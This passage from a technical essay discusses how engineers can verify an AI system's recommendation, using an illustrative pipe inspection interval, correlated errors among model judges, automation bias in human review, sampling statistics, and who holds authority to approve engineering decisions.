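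Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same pattern in newer models. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each judged which of two replies was better, and were right 91 to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If each of two models is wrong with probability *p* and their errors have correlation *ρ*, then

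chance that both are wrong = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

The table applies this to two models that are each right 92% of the time on questions with two possible answers.

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 84.6% | 88.8% |
| Both wrong | 0.6% | 4.8% |
| They disagree | 14.7% | 6.5% |
| Chance that an answer they agree on is wrong | 0.8% | 5.1% |

If the two models' errors were independent, the second model's agreement would reduce the chance that the first model is wrong from 8% to 0.8%. With the correlation that Hossain and colleagues measured, agreement reduces it only to 5.1%. Disagreement is still a useful warning, but it reveals only 40% of the first model's errors, compared with 92% if errors were independent.

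A standard formula converts the correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

The three leading models together were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges, and a panel of ten smaller ones, with a correlation of 0.21, was equivalent to 3.5. Under the formula, a panel cannot be equivalent to more than 1 ÷ *ρ* independent judges, however many models it includes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated that nine models from seven families were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, with a ceiling of 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Kohli chose questions on which people often disagree and treated the majority view of 100 people as the truth, so some of the shared "errors" may have been reasonable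 minority views.

That explanation is less plausible for questions of law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

The illustrative corrosion rate is a prediction, and predictions from different models can share errors too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong, but this is also true of people.

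If an engineer uses a second model, *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) supports choosing one from a different family. The more closely a checker's own solutions resembled the original model's, the more wrong answers it accepted. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight ones. However, the majority vote of a mixed panel of 11 models was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. A checker also has to be accurate, because a weak one adds many false alarms.

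### What each kind of check can establish

Other checks don't depend on a model's judgement. The table lists them roughly in order of how much passing each one establishes. The costs are rough estimates for a problem of moderate size.

| Check | What a pass establishes | Typical cost | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source lookup | The source contains the statement | Minutes | The source is wrong or does not apply here |
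| Units and bounds | The value is physically possible | Seconds, once someone has programmed the limits | Any plausible wrong value |
| Hand calculation | The result roughly follows from the inputs | Minutes to hours | Wrong inputs, and effects that the simple formula leaves out |
| Validated solver | A program of known accuracy gives the same result | Hours to weeks | Wrong loads, geometry or material data |
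| Benchmark with a known answer | The method solves a similar problem correctly | Hours | Errors that arise only in the real case |
| Physical measurement | The real item has this value, within the uncertainty | Hours for a wall reading, months for a corrosion test | Anything at another place or time, and faults in the instrument |
| Formal proof | The conclusion follows from the assumptions in every case | Days to months, less with AI | False assumptions, and a formal statement that differs from the intended one |

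The last two rows cover different kinds of question. A proof gives more certainty than a measurement, but only a measurement can provide new facts about the pipe.

Quick checks are worth doing first because they catch the largest errors. American engineers often state corrosion rates in mils (thousandths of an inch) a year, and 0.20 mm is 7.9 mils. If the illustrative system mistakenly reported 7.9 mm a year, the 2.0 mm margin would appear to last three months, and a simple bounds check would catch the error. However, no sensible bounds check would catch a reported rate of 0.20 mm a year that should have been 0.28 mm.

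A benchmark tests the method on a problem with an exact solution. For a cylinder under internal pressure *p*, with inner radius *a* and outer radius *b*, the stress around the inner surface is

stress = *p* × (*b*² + *a*²) ÷ (*b*² − *a*²)

For a plain cylinder with an internal pressure of 10 MPa and radii of 100 and 110 mm, Lamé's equations give a hoop stress of 105.2 MPa at the inner wall. A solver that returns 95 MPa for that stress has a fault or a badly prepared input. A solver that returns 105.2 MPa has passed the check for a plain cylinder, but may still be wrong at a nozzle.

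Someone also has to prepare the solver's input independently. If an AI system writes the input file, even a validated solver will carry any wrong load or dimension through to its results. The engineer should take those values from the drawings, or at least the few that most affect the result.

### An earlier reading of the pipe

The illustrative plant's records contain a reading of 9.4 mm from five years ago, which the AI system did not use. Assuming that it has the same standard uncertainty as today's reading, 0.15 mm, the engineer can calculate a rate without the corrosion model:

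loss = 9.4 − 8.0 = 1.4 mm

rate = 1.4 ÷ 5 = 0.28 mm a year

standard uncertainty of the rate = √(0.15² + 0.15²) ÷ 5 = 0.04 mm a year

This rate is 0.08 mm a year higher than the predicted one. The combined standard uncertainty of the difference is √(0.06² + 0.04²), or about 0.07, so the gap is only 1.1 standard uncertainties. Two sound estimates would differ by at least that much more than a quarter of the time. The earlier reading therefore does not strictly contradict the prediction, but it does change the result:

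| | AI system's prediction | Two readings |
|---|---|---|
| Corrosion rate | 0.20 mm a year | 0.28 mm a year |
| Remaining life | 10 years | 7.1 years |
| Half the remaining life | 5 years | 3.6 years |

The plant rounds 3.6 years down and sets the interval at 3.5 years instead of 5. Using the higher rate is more cautious than averaging the two rates, weighted by their stated uncertainties, which would give 0.25 mm a year and an interval of almost 4 years. The weighted average would also depend on the AI system's stated uncertainty of 0.06, which nobody has tested.

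If the wall keeps losing 0.28 mm a year, it will be 6.6 mm thick after 5 years, with a standard uncertainty of 0.34 mm. The chance that it will then be below 6.0 mm is about 3.7%, compared with the 0.14% calculated from the prediction. A 5-year interval would still pass a rule that allows a 5% risk, but by only 0.05 mm. After 3.5 years the wall would be 7.0 mm thick, and the risk would be about 0.01%.

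This check does not depend on the corrosion model, but it uses the same 8.0 mm reading as the original calculation. It also assumes that both inspectors measured the same spot. If the spot measured earlier was 0.5 mm thicker than the other when the pipe was new, the real loss is 0.9 mm and the rate is 0.18 mm a year, which would support the original prediction. The engineer should confirm the location in the inspection record before relying on the result.

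An average over five years can also hide a recent change. A loss of 0.20 mm a year for four years and 0.60 mm in the fifth would also add up to 1.4 mm. At 0.60 mm a year, the wall would reach its limit after 3.3 years, before even the earlier inspection. If the operators report a change in the past year, another reading within months would be far more useful than a better calculation.

### What simulation standards ask

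Engineers have faced a similar problem with physics simulations for decades, and they have standards for comparing a model with reality. ASME (2026) now calls its series VVUQ (verification, validation and uncertainty quantification) instead of V&V. In these standards, verification includes showing that the program solves its equations correctly. Validation means comparing the model's results with the real system for the intended use, which is a narrower meaning than in metrology.

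VVUQ 10 covers solid mechanics, such as stress in a vessel. It asks for checks of the code and of each calculation, then for experiments designed to test the model. VVUQ 20 covers fluid flow and heat transfer, and estimates accuracy for one specified variable at one specified point. Its basic quantities are

comparison error = simulated value − measured value

validation uncertainty = √(numerical² + input² + measurement²)

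where the three terms are standard uncertainties. The model's own error probably lies within about two validation uncertainties of the comparison error. For the illustrative corrosion rate, the comparison error is 0.20 − 0.28 = −0.08 mm a year. If the readings are the only known source of uncertainty, the validation uncertainty is 0.04, and the model's error probably lies between −0.16 and 0. This calculation estimates how wrong the model could be and leaves out the model's stated uncertainty of 0.06, so a model cannot pass by claiming to be vague.

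ASME's VVUQ 40, for medical devices, adds a rule for how much evidence is enough. The rule depends on the same two factors as FDA's draft guidance for drugs: model influence and decision consequence.

NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) applies to every type of model. The agency developed it in response to a 2004 report and also considered findings from the investigation into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. The standard contains 43 requirements and assesses a model separately from its individual results. The model assessment includes the history of the model's data, its verification and its validation. The assessment of a result includes the quality of the inputs, the uncertainty and whether small changes to the inputs alter the answer. A result from a well-tested model can therefore still receive a poor rating if its inputs are unreliable. Validas' *What Is NASA-STD-7009B?*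 describes the rating scale, which runs from 0 for insufficient evidence to 4. The top rating for validation requires all the model's outputs to compare well with data from the real system.

### Applying the standards to learned models

A handbook that NASA (2026) approved in February explains how to apply the standard to AI. It covers AI models that predict how a real system will behave, which would include the example corrosion model. The standard's processes may be less suitable for chatbots, so the language model that wrote the recommendation would need different tests.

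For a learned model, the handbook calls for the history of the training data and for validation data that are independent of them. Choosing test data at random can easily undermine this independence. Suppose a supplier has 1,000 readings from 50 pipes and sets aside 200 at random for testing. Nearly every test reading will come from a pipe that also supplied training data, so the test will measure how well the model interpolates between readings from the same pipes. Setting aside all the readings from ten pipes would measure how well it performs on a new pipe.

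NASA also asks whether the training data are sufficient to fit every parameter and include abnormal conditions. Training data can be "too clean", which leaves the model unable to cope with noisy inputs from a real plant. An outside engineer often cannot answer these questions. NASA notes that developers of "open" models often release the weights without the training data, which may make evaluation difficult or impossible. The engineer then relies mainly on measured outcomes from the plant's own pipes.

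A surrogate is a fast approximation of a slower model. One trained on simulations inherits all their assumptions and limitations and adds its own. If the surrogate matches the simulation to within 2% but the simulation is 10% away from reality, comparing the two will show only the 2% difference, and finding the 10% error will require measurements.

The rules for learned models are less mature than those for physics simulations. *Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Surrogate Model Predictions* (Kirsch, Rider and Fathi, 2024) states that evidence for surrogates "has yet to reach a standard form", and *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) argues that good practice has lagged behind use. An ASME subcommittee, VVUQ 70, is working on a framework for machine learning, but a framework broad enough for every field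 may be too general to help with any particular model, according to the conference session *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models*. In the meantime, engineers can use the existing comparison methods, since subtracting a measured value from a predicted one works for any type of model.

### What a proof can settle and what needs a measurement

In 2026, AI systems found proofs of major mathematical results, and these proofs can be checked in Lean, a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The rules are the same whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof, so readers have little reason to consider the author's track record.

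Part of the illustrative recommendation can take this form. With lengths in tenths of a millimetre, *d* for today's thickness and *r* for the yearly loss, an engineer could write:

```
theorem wall_ok (d r : ℝ) (hd : 80 ≤ d) (hr : r ≤ 4) :
    60 ≤ d - 5 * r := by linarith
```

The statement is that a wall at least 8.0 mm thick, losing at most 0.40 mm a year, will be at least 6.0 mm thick after 5 years. The last word makes Lean search for the proof with a standard method for inequalities. The result holds for every such wall, but Lean cannot check whether the pipe in the plant meets the two conditions.

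A proof covers only the formal statement, and a small mistake in writing that statement can change its meaning. In Lean, subtracting natural numbers never gives a negative result, so 3 − 5 equals 0. If the engineer declared *d* and *r* as natural numbers, Lean would accept a proof that the remaining thickness never falls below zero, even for a pipe with a hole in it. Someone who understands the engineering problem therefore has to read the formal statement and its definitions. They should also confirm that the file contains no extra assumptions or placeholders for missing steps. They don't have to read the proof itself, which may be thousands of lines long.

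Protein designs have to be tested in the laboratory. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) describes proteins that the company's models designed to attach to particular targets. GPT-6.2 wrote code to generate the shapes, and specialised models proposed the sequences of building blocks and helped choose candidates. OpenAI's laboratory partner tested 322 of them, and 35, or about 11%, bound their targets, according to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026). OpenAI's earlier *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* said that computer-only tests of protein models were often of limited value because it was unclear whether better scores meant greater real-world usefulness.

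The success rate depended heavily on the task. One of the five targets accounted for 18 of the 35 successes and another for only one. When the model redesigned parts of existing antibodies, 128 of 182 designs bound. Infobae notes that the rates also depend on how strictly researchers filter designs before testing and how they define binding. Binding is only a first step towards a drug. Thanh Niên's *GPT-6 của OpenAI tiến vào lĩnh vực thiết kế protein* lists stability, biological activity, safety and effectiveness among the properties still to test.

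An 11% success rate is useful in this setting because researchers can discard the failures before anyone depends on them. At that rate, testing 26 designs gives about a 95% chance of at least one success. A plant cannot set inspection intervals by trial and error, because pipes would leak when an interval was wrong.

Engineering questions resemble the proof when the answer follows entirely from stated rules, such as whether a schedule ever assigns one crane to two places at once or whether a design with given dimensions meets a code formula. They resemble the proteins when the answer depends on how real material behaves, as with the strength of a new alloy, the settlement of a foundation or the corrosion of a pipe. Many questions involve both. An engineer could prove that a plant's shutdown logic commands a valve to close whenever the pressure signal exceeds its limit, but would have to test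 the sensor and the valve to know that the signal is right and that the valve closes.

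## Making human review work at volume

An engineer with one recommendation to check, like the one for the illustrative pipe, can open the records and redo the calculation. If the same AI system covered every pipe on a large site and produced 400 outputs a day, checking each one for 6 minutes would take 40 hours a day, enough work for nearly seven reviewers with 6 hours each. A company with only one reviewer would have to choose between checking a fraction of the outputs properly and glancing at all of them. Glancing is risky because people tend to accept automated recommendations even when they have the knowledge to reject them.

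### What drives automation bias

*Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes a definition from aviation research in which automation bias leads to two types of error. A commission error is following wrong advice, such as approving a five-year interval for a pipe that will be too thin in four. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, such as a crack when the system predicts only wall loss.

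Both types of error are older than language models. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a machine's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment on omission errors with ten British breast-screening readers. On cancers that the AI system had missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% working alone and 39% with the system's help.

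People most often say that reviewers miss errors because they have seen a long run of correct outputs. Sánchez reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong rather than correct, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Every radiologist saw the correct run first, so the experiment cannot show how much of the fall the run caused.

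*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the accuracy of the first few outputs affects how well people check later ones. In the study, 2,784 online workers checked emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly copied from company reports. The first three figures were all correct for half the workers and all wrong for the other half. This made no difference to how well they checked the next seven, but three figures may be too few to form a habit. If 2% of outputs are wrong, a reviewer sees an average of 49 correct ones before each error, and nearly every check seems to have been unnecessary.

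The effort of checking has clearer effects. Half of the workers had to enter the right value whenever they rejected a figure. They missed more wrong figures than the other workers but rejected fewer correct ones by mistake, so their overall accuracy was no lower (68%, compared with 66% for the others). A plant would be worse off with this result, because a missed error there can do far more harm than a false alarm.

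The type of error affected detection much more than the extra step did. Workers caught 82% of altered digits and about 77% of values from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of errors that broke the definitions the workers had been given. Many serious engineering errors are like the last type. For example, a stress compared with the wrong code limit looks correct to a reviewer who checks only that the numbers match.

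Evidence on how workload affects automation bias is mixed. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a 2019 review, concluded that people are least likely to catch errors when they have several tasks at once, are at the end of a shift and use a system that is usually reliable. But in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), an experiment by Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, neither interruptions nor more complex tasks made the bias worse. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* reports that time pressure strengthens the bias, while *What's the Difference?* (2026) cites a pathology study in which time pressure weakened one form of it. A company therefore can't assume that a lighter workload will eliminate automation bias, although reviewers still need enough time to do the check.

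### Experiments with users of language models

The most direct test is a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Forty-four physicians, each with 20 hours of training in using AI, diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of them, the researchers had planted serious errors in the advice on three cases. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with sound advice, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases where both had sound advice, the group given errors scored about 28 points lower on the other three. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult the model.

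Twenty hours of training did not prevent the problem, but the result doesn't show that training is useless, because every physician in the trial had taken the course. The bias also applies to human advice. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert.

Some studies find little or no automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks they had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did realistic versions of their own work. In a trial in working clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, the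 notes of physicians whose patients had used a chatbot were statistically indistinguishable from other physicians' notes. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it does not show whether the physicians would have caught a wrong suggestion. Practising engineers will probably do better than online workers, but a company would have to test its own reviewers to find out how much better.

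### PaperTrail and the limits of provenance displays

Showing reviewers the evidence behind each statement seems an obvious remedy. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that splits a language model's answer into separate claims and matches them with claims and evidence in the source papers. The interface marks unsupported claims and lists relevant claims from the papers that the answer left out. The comparison interface linked sentences to source passages, as commercial tools do.

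The participants were 26 NASA researchers, who used each interface for one task. In the first task they revised a 300-word AI draft that compared four papers on Mars missions, and in the second they revised a draft that defended one of the papers against likely criticism. They were advised to spend about 20 minutes on each task.

| Average result | Ordinary source links | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
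| Trust in the language model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Similarity of the final text to the AI draft (1 = unchanged) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the finished work (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability rating | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Of the four differences, only the falls in trust and usability were statistically significant. The researchers trusted the model less but edited its text much as before. With ordinary links, people who trusted the model more also edited less (a correlation of 0.57), but this relationship disappeared with PaperTrail.

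More than half of the participants mentioned lack of time, and one reported depending on the AI more because of it. The system was slow, and its panels were cramped on a laptop. These faults could explain part of the result. The similarity score is also crude, because deleting one false sentence from a draft hardly changes it. Nobody assessed whether the final texts contained fewer errors. With 26 participants, a moderate difference in editing could have gone unnoticed.

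The study still gives companies good reason not to count a provenance display as a control merely because reviewers say it makes them more careful. A display is more likely to help if it makes the check quick and prompts the reviewer for an answer. For the illustrative pipe, the screen could open the inspection record at the right line and prompt the reviewer to say whether it shows 8.0 mm for this pipe. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) supports the first condition, citing research that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with solving the problem alone. To test the display, the company should plant errors and compare how many of them reviewers remove with and without it.

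### How much a sample can show

One reviewer with 6 hours can check 60 of the 400 outputs. If 8 of the 400 are wrong, the chance that a random 60 includes none of them is

ways to choose 60 from the 392 right outputs ÷ ways to choose 60 from all 400 = 27%

On about one day in four, the sample would contain none of the 8 errors, so even a perfect reviewer would find nothing wrong. On an average day it would contain 1.2 of them, and the other 6.8 would go into use unchecked.

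A sample with no errors puts an upper limit on the error rate. If a share *p* of outputs is wrong, the chance of *n* clean checks is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest error rate still plausible at 95% confidence, roughly 3 ÷ *n*.

| Clean random checks | Error rate is below | Working days at 60 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 1 |
| 300 | 1% | 5 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 |
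| 30,000 | 0.01% | 500 |

Even after 60 clean checks, about 18 of the day's 400 outputs could plausibly be wrong. Pooling a week's clean checks lowers the highest plausible error rate to 1%, provided the system and the type of work stay the same.

The table's figures also hold only if the reviewer catches every error in the sample. If automation bias lowers the catch rate to 70%, 60 clean checks show only that the error rate is below about 7%, and the chance of finding nothing on a day with 8 errors rises from 27% to about 41%. A company therefore can't tell how low its error rate is from clean samples unless it knows its reviewers' catch rate.

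### Dip samples and when they are not enough

The surveyors' standard by Pullinger and Rowlands usually requires a written decision on each output, but treats this as generally neither necessary nor proportionate for automated or high-volume outputs. For these, firms must instead take randomised dip samples at regular intervals, and they remain accountable for every output, including those nobody checked.

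Random selection matters because reviewers who choose for themselves may pick short or familiar items, which would invalidate the arithmetic above. The standard gives no sample size or interval, so a firm could check five outputs a month and claim to comply. Five clean checks would show only that the error rate is below about 45%. It would be better to decide what error rate the firm can tolerate and calculate the number of checks from that. The firm should also decide beforehand what happens when a check fails. One error in 60 raises the highest plausible error rate to nearly 8%, which may justify withholding that day's outputs.

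Sampling estimates how often a system is wrong but leaves most individual errors in place. That is acceptable for document labels or draft meeting notes, where someone can correct a mistake later with little trouble. It is unacceptable when a single error could release toxic gas or bring down a structure, unless another safeguard would reliably stop the harm. Sampling is also not a practical way to show that errors are extremely rare in such cases, because showing that the error rate is below even 1 in 10,000 would take 500 days of checks that find no errors.

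Suppose 40 of the 400 outputs concern pipes whose failure could kill someone. Checking all 40 takes 4 hours and leaves time for a random 20 of the other 360. If errors are spread evenly, the reviewer finds 1.2 errors a day on average, as many as by checking a random 60, but now sees every output about those pipes. If there are too many of these outputs for the reviewer to check, the company needs more reviewers or fewer AI recommendations.

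### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Evidence | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | Reduces over-reliance in experiments | Takes about as long as working without AI |
| Seeded errors | Measure the catch rate well; little evidence that they raise it | Someone has to write realistic errors and remove them afterwards |
| Required reasons | Mostly indirect | Stock phrases; discourages rejection if only rejections need a reason |
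| Second reviewers | Established in breast screening; joint decisions failed in flight simulators | Doubles the time |
| Risk-weighted review | A large randomised trial in breast screening | Depends on how well the risk score works |
| Warning lights based on other models | One randomised trial | Other models may share the error |

A reviewer who makes a judgement before seeing the AI's answer can't use that answer as a starting point. For the illustrative pipe, the reviewer would see the thickness, the limit and the inspection history, write down an interval, and only then see the AI's "5 years". However, the pathology study in *What's the Difference?* found that when AI advice matched a pathologist's own mistaken estimate, it reinforced the mistake. Reviewers should therefore keep checking a high-risk output even when it matches their own judgement.

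Seeded errors are known mistakes that someone slips into the reviewer's queue. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20, the estimated catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 88%. That interval is too wide to be useful, and narrowing it takes months of seeding or pooled results from several reviewers. The seeds must also resemble real errors. Given the results of Beck and colleagues, a test using altered digits would produce a far higher catch rate than one using misapplied rules. A good seed for the pipe would be a minimum thickness taken from the code table for another grade of steel.

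Reviewers should have to give reasons for approvals as well as rejections, because otherwise approving is easier. *Check the box!* reports that people in flight simulators who were responsible for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. Beck and colleagues found no benefit from offering a £0.75 bonus to the most accurate tenth of workers, though this is little evidence about larger rewards.

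A second reviewer helps only if the two reviewers work separately. *Check the box!* reports that flight crews who decided together were as prone to automation bias as individuals. Many breast-screening programmes, including Germany's, have two radiologists read each image independently and resolve disagreements afterwards, as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes. Two reviewers who each catch 70% of errors will together catch 91% if their misses are unrelated, but little more than 70% if they tend to miss the same errors.

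The best evidence is for risk-weighted review, which the Swedish MASAI trial tested in about 106,000 women. An AI system scored each mammogram, then two radiologists read the high-risk images and one read the rest (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*). About 90% of images had a single reader (*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*). Sánchez reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, while their reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds, which would reveal missed cases, were no more common (1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 with standard reading).

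A radiologist looked at every image in the trial, so it does not support leaving low-risk engineering outputs unread. The radiologists also saw the system's advice, so the allocation of readers was not the only change. If the risk score comes from the model under review, a confident error will land in the low-risk group. Random checks in that group can catch such errors.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, tested warning lights. Seventy-two physicians received advice from ChatGPT-5.1, with planted errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light based on three other language models' ratings of the advice. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The result is encouraging, but other models can probably spot planted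 errors more easily than errors that a model makes by itself, which they often share.

### Signs that review is only nominal

A company can find most of the following signs in its approval logs:

- Approvals take less time than reading the item would. Someone who approves all 400 outputs in 6 hours spends 54 seconds on each.
- The reviewer approves items in batches, or mostly in the last hour of the shift.
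- Nobody opens the source records before approving.
- The same comment appears on many approvals.
- Seeded errors pass.
- The reviewer never rejects anything.

A reviewer may reject few outputs because the system is very good. If 2% of outputs are wrong, the chance that 300 in a row are right is 0.2%, so a reviewer who approves 300 without a rejection is either missing errors or working with a better system than the company thought. The company can find out which by planting known errors among the outputs. Sánchez proposes tracking how often clinicians override AI advice, but says the idea still needs testing. A target for rejections would be a mistake, since reviewers could meet it by rejecting sound outputs.

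A long approval time is weak evidence that a reviewer checked a figure properly. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, workers spent almost the same time on wrong figures as on right ones, averaging 54 and 55 seconds respectively.

### Does human oversight control anything?

Critics argue that requiring human review can do harm. Samsami summarises Green's study of rules requiring human review of government algorithms, which argues that the rules give responsibility to people who lack the information, time or standing to exercise it, and so give a system legitimacy without controlling it. The company can point to a reviewer, and the reviewer takes the blame for errors that nobody could have caught in the time available.

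Two further findings in the review by Sánchez support the critics. In a trial with 50 physicians, GPT-4 alone scored 92% on difficult written cases, while physicians with access to it scored 76% and those without it scored 74%. Adding a person can therefore lose much of a model's advantage. The review also reports that hundreds of US hospitals used a commercial program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. The program missed two-thirds of cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw one patient at a time, so they could not see the overall failure rate.

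Defenders reply that these are failures of badly designed oversight. Samsami accepts the critique but concludes that companies should state in numbers how much output they have and how much their reviewers can check, in a document that an auditor can test. For example, "One engineer checks all 40 high-consequence outputs and a random 20 of the other 360, at 6 minutes each" would meet this standard, but "A qualified engineer reviews all recommendations" would not. MASAI is the defenders' best evidence that people and AI can do better together than people alone when the process is well designed.

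The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because the critics' examples mostly involve review that nobody had measured. A plant can also settle the question for itself by measuring how well its reviewers perform. Review that catches 70% of realistic seeded errors and rarely rejects sound outputs is a working control, but review that catches 10% is not, even if the written procedure treats it as one. The sepsis case shows that someone also has to compare the system's outputs with later outcomes across many cases, which reviewers can't do by checking outputs individually.

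Reviewers also need the power to act on what they find. In the example, if they find a serious error among the 60 outputs they check, they need to be able to hold back the 340 unchecked ones without having to justify the lost production that afternoon. A plant that releases all 400 every day, whatever reviewers find in the sample, has the kind of oversight the critics describe.

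## Who may authorise a decision and what the approval must show

A reviewer can hold back unchecked outputs only if someone with authority has granted that power. The earlier thickness reading gave the plant good reason to prefer a 3.5-year inspection interval for the illustrative pipe to the AI system's 5 years, but the new interval also needs an authorised person's approval before it takes effect.

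### Where authority comes from

Authority over engineering decisions has five main sources, and one decision often needs several of them. For example, *Rules of Professional Conduct* (Evans, 2026) traces the power of North Carolina's licensing board to a statute that regulates engineering to safeguard life, health and property.

| Source | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Sets who may practise and which decisions need official approval | A state law reserves engineering work for licensed people |
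| Licensure | Lets a named person sign and seal engineering documents within that person's competence | An engineer seals the drawings for a bridge |
| Regulator | Accepts, refuses or orders something under powers the law gives it | A building department refuses a permit |
| Employer's delegation | Lets a person or post decide certain matters for the company | A plant's inspection engineer sets intervals for its pipes |
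| Contract | Lets one party decide matters that affect another | An owner's engineer rejects a contractor's welds |

A professional licence and delegated authority do not substitute for one another. A licensed consultant cannot set the plant's inspection interval without the owner's agreement, and a manager with delegated power over maintenance cannot seal a bridge drawing. Many US states exempt engineers who work on their own employer's equipment from licensing, so at many plants the company's written delegation matters most.

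An AI system has none of these powers. The North Carolina Office of Administrative Hearings' *21 NCAC 56 .0502 Application Procedure* requires applicants for an engineering licence to submit an educational and work history, pass two examinations and name five referees, three of them licensed engineers. The board can later suspend or revoke the licence. Software has no licence to suspend or revoke, and it cannot hold a post or sign a contract, although its supplier can.

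Greater accuracy would not give an AI model the authority to approve a decision. A retired engineer may judge pipes better than anyone at the plant and still have no power to approve an inspection interval. Someone also has to decide how accurate the model must be, and for which pipes, and that decision needs authority too. A legislature could give legal force to an AI system's decisions, but the authority would come from the statute. Similarly, if a company lets software apply limits that an engineer approved in advance, the authority comes from the engineer's approval.

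### Responsible charge in North Carolina

A licensed engineer in North Carolina may seal a document only if they were in responsible charge of the work "through direct control and personal supervision". They must have full professional knowledge of the work and control over it. The rule adds four conditions, shown here with what each could mean for the illustrative pipe.

| The engineer must | Illustrative pipe |
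|---|---|
| Have and exercise the authority to review, change, reject or approve the work, both in progress and when finished | Choose the inputs before the AI run, and replace the 5-year interval if the evidence does not support it |
| Know the scope of the work, its limitations and its special requirements | Know that a new feedstock could make the interval too long |
| Be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions in enough detail to show proficiency | Explain why the interval uses 0.28 mm a year and not 0.20, and why it is half the remaining life |
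| Accept full responsibility for the work | Answer for the interval even though an AI system proposed the first version |

The engineer must exercise the authority as well as have it, so a right to reject would not be enough if the engineer had no time to use it. The engineer also bears the burden of proof and must keep the calculations, drawings and other records that demonstrate responsible charge.

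The rule took this form in 2024. Eben's *Rules regulating how Professional Engineers exercise "Responsible charge" have changed* explains that an engineer could previously exercise responsible charge only over an employee. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors' *Responsible Charge Rule Amendment Article* (2024) confirms that the new version drops the word "employee". The old definition also covered client contacts, financial control and staff training. Knowledge of the work and control over it are much easier to apply to software than those criteria, because software is not employed or trained as staff are.

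The rule does not mention AI, but the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors applied it to AI in its July 2025 guidelines. Engineers should give AI tools only data they have checked for accuracy and completeness, and should know about any later changes to those data. The board also requires that engineers be able to reproduce an output without AI. The approved interval meets this requirement, unlike the AI system's 5 years, because the engineer can rework it on paper from the two readings and the code limit.

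Legal 500's *Reasonable Control* (2026), an article about architects, argues that a professional need not understand everything a tool does internally, but should be able to test its output, recognise its limits and withhold approval. This looser standard of control is more realistic for learned models, though an engineer in North Carolina would still have to satisfy the board.

### Binding rules and advice

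The many documents professional bodies have published on AI differ widely in legal force. The Florida Administrative Code's *Use of Computer Software and Hardware* (1993) is a binding, one-sentence rule that makes engineers responsible for the results of any software they use. This covers AI, though the rule does not name it.

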